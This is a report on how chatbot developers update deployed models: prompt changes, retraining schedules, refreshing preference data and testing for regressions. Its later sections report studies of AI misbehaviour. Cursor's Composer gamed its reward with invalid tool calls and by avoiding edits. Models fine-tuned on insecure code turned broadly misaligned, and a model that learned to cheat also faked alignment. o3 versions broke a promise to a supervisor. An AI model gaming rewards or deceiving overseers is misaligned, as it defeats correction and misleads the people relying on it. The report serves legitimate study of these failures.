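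Changes to reasoning time are just as easy to make, and mistakes in them can be hard to notice. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking on purpose and the Extended setting by accident. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended only the next day. A model that reasons for less time still gives fluent answers, so a user might have blamed a poor answer on a hard question. A developer can guard against such mistakes by testing the settings it did not intend to change.

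The most serious prompt failures of 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its review process. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring.

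In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI traced this to a change in the software around the model that added old instructions to Grok's prompt and was live for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. On a site with many extremist posts, this led Grok to repeat extremist views. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause.

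These incidents are a reason not to treat a prompt edit as a minor change. One person could change what Grok told the public within hours, without the data collection and training run that would give colleagues time to object. That speed also let xAI undo the changes. A developer can require a second person's approval and a short set of automated tests before any edit takes effect, and still keep most of the speed.

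Routing works best when the developer already has a model that handles the problem well. As a stopgap, OpenAI routed ChatGPT conversations with people in acute distress to slower reasoning models until it had retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle them just as well.

Anthropic has used routing to keep a strong model away from risky requests. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. With this routing, Anthropic doesn't have to train the new model to handle every such request safely, but it has to keep two older models running, and an update to either can change what users of Opus 5.5 receive.

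Filters and user settings have narrower uses. A filter can block a dangerous answer but can't improve a poor one. Settings suit matters of taste, such as warmth or the length of reasoning. They work poorly against flattery, because users who enjoy being praised for a bad plan have little reason to turn the flattery off.

### A simple model of timing

If none of the cheaper changes is enough, the developer has to decide how long to wait before retraining. A simple model shows the trade-off between the main costs. Its figures are hypothetical.

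Suppose each update costs C, and a model's behaviour gradually becomes outdated after release. The developer's weekly loss starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time since the update, reaching a × t after t weeks. If a is $0.1 million per week squared, the developer is losing $0.1 million a week after one week and $1 million a week after ten.

With an update every T weeks, the losses between two updates add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by the number of weeks gives the average weekly cost:

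average cost = C/T + aT/2

Frequent updates make the first term large, and rare updates make the second one large. The average is lowest where the two terms are equal:

T = √(2C/a)

With C at $5 million, this gives √(10/0.1) = 10 weeks, at an average cost of $1 million a week.

Now suppose each update also carries a 5% risk of a serious failure that would cost $300 million. The expected cost of failure is $15 million, which raises C to $20 million and the best interval to 20 weeks. The table compares several intervals:

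| Weeks between updates | Average weekly cost, C = $5m | Average weekly cost, C = $20m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.25m | $4.25m |
| 10 | $1.00m | $2.50m |
| 20 | $1.25m | $2.00m |
| 40 | $2.13m | $2.50m |

Because of the square root, making updates four times as expensive only doubles the best interval. A developer also doesn't need to know C and a very precisely, because the cost changes little near its lowest point. With C at $5 million, any interval between 7 and 14 weeks costs at most 7% more than the best one.

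The risk of failure matters far more here than the price of training, so testing is a good investment. If another $2 million of tests per update cut the risk from 5% to 1%, C would fall from $20 million to $10 million: $5 million for the update, $2 million for the tests and $3 million for the remaining risk. The best interval would then shorten to about 14 weeks, and the average cost would fall from $2 million a week to about $1.4 million.

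Cheaper substitutes for retraining, such as prompt changes, reduce a, the rate at which losses grow. If prompt changes halved a, the best retraining interval at the original cost of $5 million would rise from 10 weeks to about 14.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- Losses can jump. A newly discovered danger to users calls for action that day, however recent the last update was.
- An update rarely brings the loss back to zero, since a new model has faults of its own.
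- The risk of failure may depend on the interval. Waiting longer can mean combining more changes in one update, which makes a bad combination harder to trace.
- The developer may not bear all the costs. Harm to a user counts in a only to the extent that it leads to lost customers, lawsuits or regulation, or that the developer cares about it for its own sake.

Customers' retesting is another cost that the developer doesn't pay directly. Suppose 1,000 business customers each spend three weeks of an engineer's time on every update, at $4,000 a week. That is $12 million per update, more than twice the developer's own $5 million. Counting both would lengthen the best interval between updates from 10 weeks to about 18. Letting customers stay on an old snapshot reduces the retesting cost because they can skip some updates.

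Comparing the model's 10 weeks with the nine weeks between ChatGPT's changes of weights would also be a poor test of the model, because the interval depends only on the ratio of C to a, and many pairs of values give the same interval. For example, an update that cost $50 million would also be due every 10 weeks if losses grew ten times as fast.

### Research on when to retrain

Researchers have studied the same trade-off for systems with measurable errors, such as fraud detectors. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) divides time into periods, and in each one the developer either keeps the old model or retrains it. Keeping it incurs a staleness cost, for example the expected number of wrong answers, while retraining incurs a retraining cost but no staleness cost. The best schedule has the lowest total cost. This setup is close to the simple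 model above, except that staleness can grow unevenly and the developer can decide again each period.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a similar total but drop the assumption that a newly trained model has no losses. They express the price of retraining as a ratio, α, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They also assume a limit, L, on how much the error rate can differ between a model trained on one period's data and a model trained on the next. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is then at most

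T − √(α/L)

Suppose a bank plans its fraud detection over 12 months. One retraining costs as much as getting 36% of a month's predictions wrong, so α is 0.36. Each month of newer data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, so L is 0.01. The square root of α/L is 6, and subtracting that from 12 gives the limit, so the bank should retrain at most six times. If retraining cost four times as much, the square root would be 12 and the limit would be zero, so the bank should keep its model all year.

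The limit is a maximum, and the best number of retrainings can be far lower. If the error rate rose by one point a month, the simple formula would give an interval of √(2 × 0.36/0.01), or about 8.5 months, which means one retraining in the year.

A common alternative is an alarm that triggers retraining whenever incoming data differ enough from the training data. Regol and colleagues found that such alarms work well when retraining is cheap but go off far too often when it is expensive, because they ignore its cost. Their method forecasts how both the current model and a retrained one would perform, and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets.

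A chatbot's developer can apply the lesson about alarms more easily than the forecasting method. A rise in complaints about flattery is a reason to investigate, and a prompt change may be enough to fix the problem. But the forecasts need a history of errors measured on one agreed scale. A bank can count missed frauds and put a price on them, while people disagree about whether a blunt answer is an error. A developer could instead track separate rates, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests or agrees with false claims, but would still have to decide how much each matters.

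### Do capability releases set the pace?

Every newly pre-trained model needs post-training before it can serve as a chatbot, so a developer that plans to release a more capable model can correct its values during that step at little extra cost. This suggests that the release schedule determines when values change, rather than the need to fix behaviour.

The simple model supports this for gradual ageing. Suppose new models arrive every R weeks and bring the behaviour up to date for free. An extra update halfway between two releases would reduce the losses from aR²/2 to aR²/4, so it is worth making only if the saving, also aR²/4, is more than C. For ChatGPT's free users, the median gap between newly named models was a little over 10 weeks. With R at 10 and the earlier figures, the extra update would save $2.5 million and cost $5 million, so losses would have to grow twice as fast for it to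 break even.

ChatGPT's record fits this fairly well. Of the eight changes for free users that clearly involved new weights, seven came with a newly named model. The exception was the October 2025 retraining for people in distress, where waiting could have done serious harm. It also fell within the series' longest gap between named models, 97 days. The model would predict this kind of exception, but a single case is weak evidence.

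However, a new name does not always mean a more capable model. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3 Instant largely as an improvement in tone and conversational flow that "directly reflects user feedback", with fewer needless caveats. It was also more accurate, but OpenAI released it in large part because of how the earlier model behaved. If updates of unclear type are counted, nine of the fifteen changes for free users, including GPT-5.3 Instant, were mainly about the manner or quality of everyday answers or about care for users.

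GPT-4o's updates are also hard to explain by capability releases alone. Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI gave the model new weights at least four times under the same name. It described the first update as "not a new frontier-class model". Over the same months it released several reasoning models and GPT-4.5 separately, so it was willing to retrain its everyday model on a different schedule from its capability releases.

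Competition has made releases more frequent overall. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days. In a chart it reproduced, the average for 2023 was 73 days. But the 14 models belong to several lines. In the same article, Anthropic's Opus models are dated 28 May, 24 July and 22 September. Those gaps of 57 and 60 days are close to the nine weeks between new weights in ChatGPT.

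The timing of releases suggests that developers watch each other closely. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released new models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said all the companies were speeding up and attributed part of the recent rush to people returning from their summer holidays. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other later that month. Training a model takes longer than a few hours, so a rival's launch can affect when a finished model is released much more easily than when its training began.

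Companies also compete on how their models behave. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists likely reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, including a strong new model from OpenAI and people's dislike of three successive versions of Claude Opus. If customers leave because they dislike how a model behaves, the company has a commercial reason to fix that behaviour by releasing the next model sooner.

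## Refreshing preference data before it goes stale

Once a developer has decided to retrain, it needs preference data that still suits the model. Stored comparisons can go out of date in four ways. Take the record from the restaurant example, in which a grader preferred a cautious answer to a flattering one:

| What has changed | Effect on the old record | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's responses | The current model no longer writes answers like either of these, so the record is little help in judging its new ones | Have graders compare new responses |
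| People's uses and expectations | Users now upload a whole business plan and expect the model to check the figures | Collect new prompts |
| Facts and norms | The cautious answer relied on a tax rule that has since changed | Correct the record or drop it |
| The behaviour specification | A new rule tells the model to ask about savings and debts first, and neither answer does | Relabel the pair or write new answers |

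A developer can keep an old judgement alongside new data if only the model or its users have changed, because the judgement may still be right. But if a fact or a rule has changed, training on the old judgement can teach the model something wrong.

### Why reward models fail on new responses

During reinforcement learning, the developer's software usually maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

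total reward = score − λ × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. To estimate it, the software takes answers from the model in training, calculates how many times more likely each has become since training began, and averages the logarithms. An answer that has become 20 times more likely contributes ln 20, or about 3. λ sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

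Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ at 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant. Drift typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. By the preference formula, a grader would prefer an answer with a 0.1-point lead only 52.5% of the time, so the penalty did little to limit drift.

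The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on responses like those that graders have compared. Suppose graders kept choosing answers that mention one or two risks of the restaurant plan. The reward model may learn to reward mentions of risk, and score an answer that lists fifteen even higher. No grader has judged such a list, because the earlier model never wrote one. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it pushes the model towards the kinds of answers that were rarest in the reward model's training data.

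Some early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness, on which the model's scores had reached the extreme upper end of the comparison data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human graders and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. As drift grew, the true score rose and then fell, roughly following

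true score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the drift, and α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting model's level at e times that distance, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the drift. If quality peaked at a drift of 50, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 370.

In these experiments the KL penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Both methods limit the damage from a poor reward model but don't improve the reward model itself. Adding comparisons did improve it, once there were at least about 2,000. But, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data size, so a developer can't use their results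 to calculate how many new comparisons it needs.

### Weekly refreshes in 2022 and 2023

The most direct remedy is to collect on-policy comparisons and retrain the reward model on them. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week. They trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. Then they trained a new reward model and assistant. Because training had pushed the assistant towards high scores, its responses supplied the high-scoring examples that the earlier data lacked.

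They also tested whether the improvement came from fresh responses or just from more data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early, intermediate and the newest models. They then used each to train an assistant with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant based on the mixture. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so fresh data may not improve refusals as much.

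Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for its open model Llama 2 and trained five successive versions of the model. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without examples from the latest model, so Meta gathered new ones before each round of tuning. The last version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge, but human graders rated the two about level, with Llama 2 winning 36% of the time and tying 31.5%. Meta also changed its training method between versions, so these results don't isolate the effect of fresh data as Anthropic's experiment does.

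Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, which made it worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta included the best responses from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

Both companies ran these weekly cycles during development without releasing a new public model every week. So a developer can refresh its data much more often than it updates its public model.

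### How quickly a reward model ages

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came out after the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with graders on four batches of comparisons. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

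| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sep 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 Oct 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 Nov 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 Dec 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing by the next batch, 25 days later, and then got no worse, whereas the simple model of timing assumed that losses grow steadily after an update. On a harder kind of comparison, in which graders chatted with the characters themselves, the reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing.

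The drop probably has several causes, since the product and its users changed along with the model. Peculiarities of each batch may also explain some of it. The older data remained useful, though, and adding new batches did not make the reward models worse on earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the grading instructions almost unchanged, so that labels from different months did not contradict each other.

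Meta also tested the effect of fresh prompts by training the same starting model once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the fresh prompts raised use per active user by 10.6% and the share of people using the characters by 1.6%. More use was Meta's goal, but it doesn't prove that people were better off.

A developer can tell when a reward model is going stale by regularly having graders compare a sample of the current model's responses and checking how often the reward model agrees with them. A sample of 1,000 comparisons gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, far smaller than the drops in the table. At the crowdworker price of $1.30 per comparison, each check would cost $1,300.

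### Limits of fresh data

Repeated refreshes bring smaller and smaller gains. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated graders. The reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the same early version of the model also worked best. When training continued from the latest version instead, a model that had learned to exploit its reward model often failed to recover.

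The study used simulated graders with fixed preferences, which favours keeping old data. The result applies when only the model has changed, so developers whose rules have changed can't rely on it.

Training a model on its own responses, called on-policy data, can sometimes make it worse. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found this with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when examining methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The paper treats the quality and diversity of responses as separate factors from their source, and a weak model's own answers may give graders little to choose between. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to several versions at once to keep the data varied.

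Some newer methods are meant to make old comparisons more useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to stored responses that the current language model is likely to produce. This improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks, but weighting can't help if all the stored responses are unlike what the language model now writes.

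Old human work can also be worse than the current model's output in most respects but better in a few. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in translation, where companies can't afford to have people correct a new set of texts every time they replace the model. An old correction may be clumsier than the new model's translation but get one technical term right. Training the model to imitate the correction would make its translations clumsier. The paper's method therefore learns which of two texts people preferred without copying either.

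### Changing uses and expectations

The prompts that people send also change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided real English-language prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into twelve periods. They trained small models on earlier prompts and compared them with models whose training data ran up to the test period. In one example, a model trained on data up to period 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from period 7 and tied 15%. The later data also included later responses from OpenAI's models, so better example answers may explain part of the difference.

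Prompts differed much more between regions than over time. On a similarity scale where values near 0 mean very different prompts, the average was 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions. A developer launching in a new country may therefore need new data sooner than one whose users have stayed the same for a year.

Prompts change gradually. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The share of mathematics, coding and longer conversations grew over the long term, but many prompts repeated or nearly repeated those from earlier months, and one month's prompts were often a good guide to the next month's.

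People's standards change too, even for models that stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of fixed models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or declare both answers bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among voters whom the researchers could follow over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain the increase.

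In 2024, voters who picked a winner kept choosing the stronger model at about the same rate, while "both are bad" votes kept rising. Records of which answer someone preferred therefore go out of date more slowly than ratings such as "good" or "acceptable". Chen and colleagues corrected the ratings by estimating each month's change in strictness from votes on other models and subtracting it, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

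### Changing facts and norms

A grader in 2024 may have rightly preferred an answer that gave that year's tax threshold, but the same answer may be wrong in 2026. Most evidence of this kind of ageing comes from text in general. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that the topics, wording and meaning of web text shift from year to year. Models did worse as the time between their training and test texts grew, especially when the test text was newer. This is indirect evidence about preference data, where many judgements concern tone or honesty and don't depend on the date.

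One remedy is to give older comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) multiplies a comparison's weight by a fixed factor for each period that passes. With a factor of 0.9 per month, a comparison made a year before the newest one counts for 28% as much. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this worked when preferences drifted, while a standard method that treated all data alike got worse. The weakness is that the weight depends only on age, so a two-year-old judgement against lying loses as much influence as a two-year-old judgement about tax.

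A change in norms is also hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, more often on hard comparisons. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning by considering fewer factors, while others changed without a clear pattern.

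Preference data can change from one year to the next even when people's values haven't. A developer can ask some graders the same questions twice within a few days to learn how much their answers vary anyway. Random changes of mind mostly cancel out across a large group, so a shift in the majority view is better evidence of a new norm than individual graders changing their answers.

### Rewriting the rules

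When a developer revises its behaviour specification, old labels may reflect rules that no longer apply. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI write that changing a model's safety behaviour can mean adding or relabelling data at considerable expense. They instead write the desired behaviour as short rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and have a language model grade responses against them during training. A model trained this way scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. To change the desired behaviour, the developer can edit a rule and have the language model grade responses again.

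Developers can relabel old data in a similar way. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) takes comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, picks the five most relevant safety rules for each pair of responses, and has software choose the better response again. It then trains a reward model on the new labels.

Relabelling can only change which of the two stored responses is preferred. If neither follows the new rule, the developer needs a new response. Automatic grading repeats any misreading of the rule across all the labels, so people should check a sample of them before the developer trains on the data.

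### Cursor's cycle of a few hours

The fastest known retraining cycles belong to Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

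0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method needs data from the model it is adjusting, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

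In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from their interactions.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards, based for example on whether they keep an edit or complain about it.
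3. The software adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs automated tests for significant regressions, including CursorBench, its own set of real programming tasks.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version Cursor is training. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how certain the smaller gains are.

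Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

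### Why a general assistant is harder to update this way

Programmers can often tell quickly whether a suggestion works. Users of Cursor's Composer model usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about their savings may not learn for years whether it was good, and may never report the result.

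A programmer's reaction also better reflects their real interest. Code that doesn't run is annoying however politely the model presents it, but someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may be delighted, and training on that delight would teach the model to flatter. Even in coding, the reward distorted one part of Composer's manner, how often it asked questions.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a later version of its model with feedback on single messages, rather than relying on general rewards alone to shape its manner. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model could have done better, sees how the hint changes the model's word probabilities, and trains the model to respond that way without the hint. It used this method for both communication style and coding. A general assistant could be trained the same way, but somebody would still have to decide what better behaviour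 is.

A bad answer to someone in crisis may do more lasting harm than a bad code edit, which a programmer can undo. It is also harder for the developer to spot, because such conversations are rare and a few hours of data may hold too few to reveal a fault. Automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but the long trial conversations that OpenAI's staff have with a new model would not. A new version would also be out before outside evaluators had finished testing the old one.

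### What thumbs-up data adds and distorts

General chatbots collect quick reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, from users with real problems, whose priorities may differ from those of paid graders. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in "Love" reactions. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether users would give more of them.

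None of those ten versions had been trained directly on the predicted reactions. When Han and colleagues added these predictions to the training reward, the signal became less trustworthy. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for "Love". A weight of 0.1 raised "Love" reactions by 9.7% in a live test, and 0.3 raised them by 28%. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on reactions, the model began to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

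Only about 0.1% of messages received a "Love" reaction, and these clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely react with "Love" when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions to Meta's AI characters. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common, so the data rewarded flattery. Users also tended to skip a clarifying question and react to the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions. Composer, by contrast, asked too many questions. Nie and colleagues used these signals only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, not directly in reinforcement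 learning. OpenAI had used thumbs-up data as an extra reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

Reactions are ratings of single responses, so rising standards can affect them as well. If users become stricter, an unchanged model may get fewer thumbs-ups each month, and its developer may look for a regression that isn't there. Showing the old and new versions to randomly chosen users in the same week avoids this, because users judge both by the same standards.

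## Testing an update for unwanted changes

An update can cause regressions even when the preference data is good, because training meant to change one behaviour usually changes others too. Before release, the developer has to find these side effects and decide whether they are acceptable.

### Why training one behaviour changes others

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common even when that behaviour isn't itself rewarded. Suppose a developer rewards correct answers about tax, and the correct answers also tend to be curt. Training makes those answers more likely, so the model becomes curter even though no grader favoured curtness.

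*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated model that picks from a fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but a second trait was correlated with quality. During training, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the actions showed the trait, training couldn't change it.

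The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of training pushes a model towards a behaviour:

push = k × π × A

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is how far those answers score above the average for the same prompt (in standard deviations), and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. If half of all answers contain a compliment and score 0.1 above average, the push is 0.05k. If 1% of answers contain a joke and score 1.0 above average, the push is 0.01k. A common habit that scores slightly above average can therefore spread faster than a rare one that scores far above it.

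The Beam researchers used this approach to predict the effects of reinforcement learning and compared their predictions with the results of 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before training helped predict its frequency afterwards, but the predictions were more accurate when they also included the behaviour's advantage under the reward. A developer can make a similar check by looking for habits that are already common in the model's answers and that the reward model happens to score highly.

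### Training on harmless data

Even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got a 5, the most harmful rating:

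| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training, or practice at helping with every request may make it less likely to refuse any. Adding between 250 and 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to about 20–22%, still around four times the starting rate.

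These are old models, and the experiment copied how customers adapt a model to their own needs. A developer's own post-training usually includes far more safety data. But the effect persists in newer small models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on correct medical advice. The refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which was tested with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and each used only 35 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

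### Narrow faults with broad effects

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

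Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither dataset had a similar effect, so they suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the flawed code itself. A few thousand training examples with a hidden fault could therefore change a model's behavior well beyond the task they belong to.

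How much misalignment increases depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that its deception score rose by 23.1 percentage points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made all four model families it tested less aligned, including two recent ones from Qwen. But Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which such training produced a misalignment rate of only 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, so a good record before an update offers little protection.

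### Learning to cheat and to please the grader

Training can cause similar damage without any bad examples if the model can game its reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments used for training. According to Kaplan's summary, the model became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. More safety training on chat-style prompts improved its results on chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

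Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute studied the same effect in 2026 outside a large developer's own training. They found low rates of misalignment, but their error bars were fairly wide, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. Cheating is common enough to take seriously. For example, Cursor's Composer learned two ways of gaming its reward while it was in use.

A model can also learn to do whatever it expects to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from four stages of one training run. They changed what the model believed about its grader, the software that scores its answers during training, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

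They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

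| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

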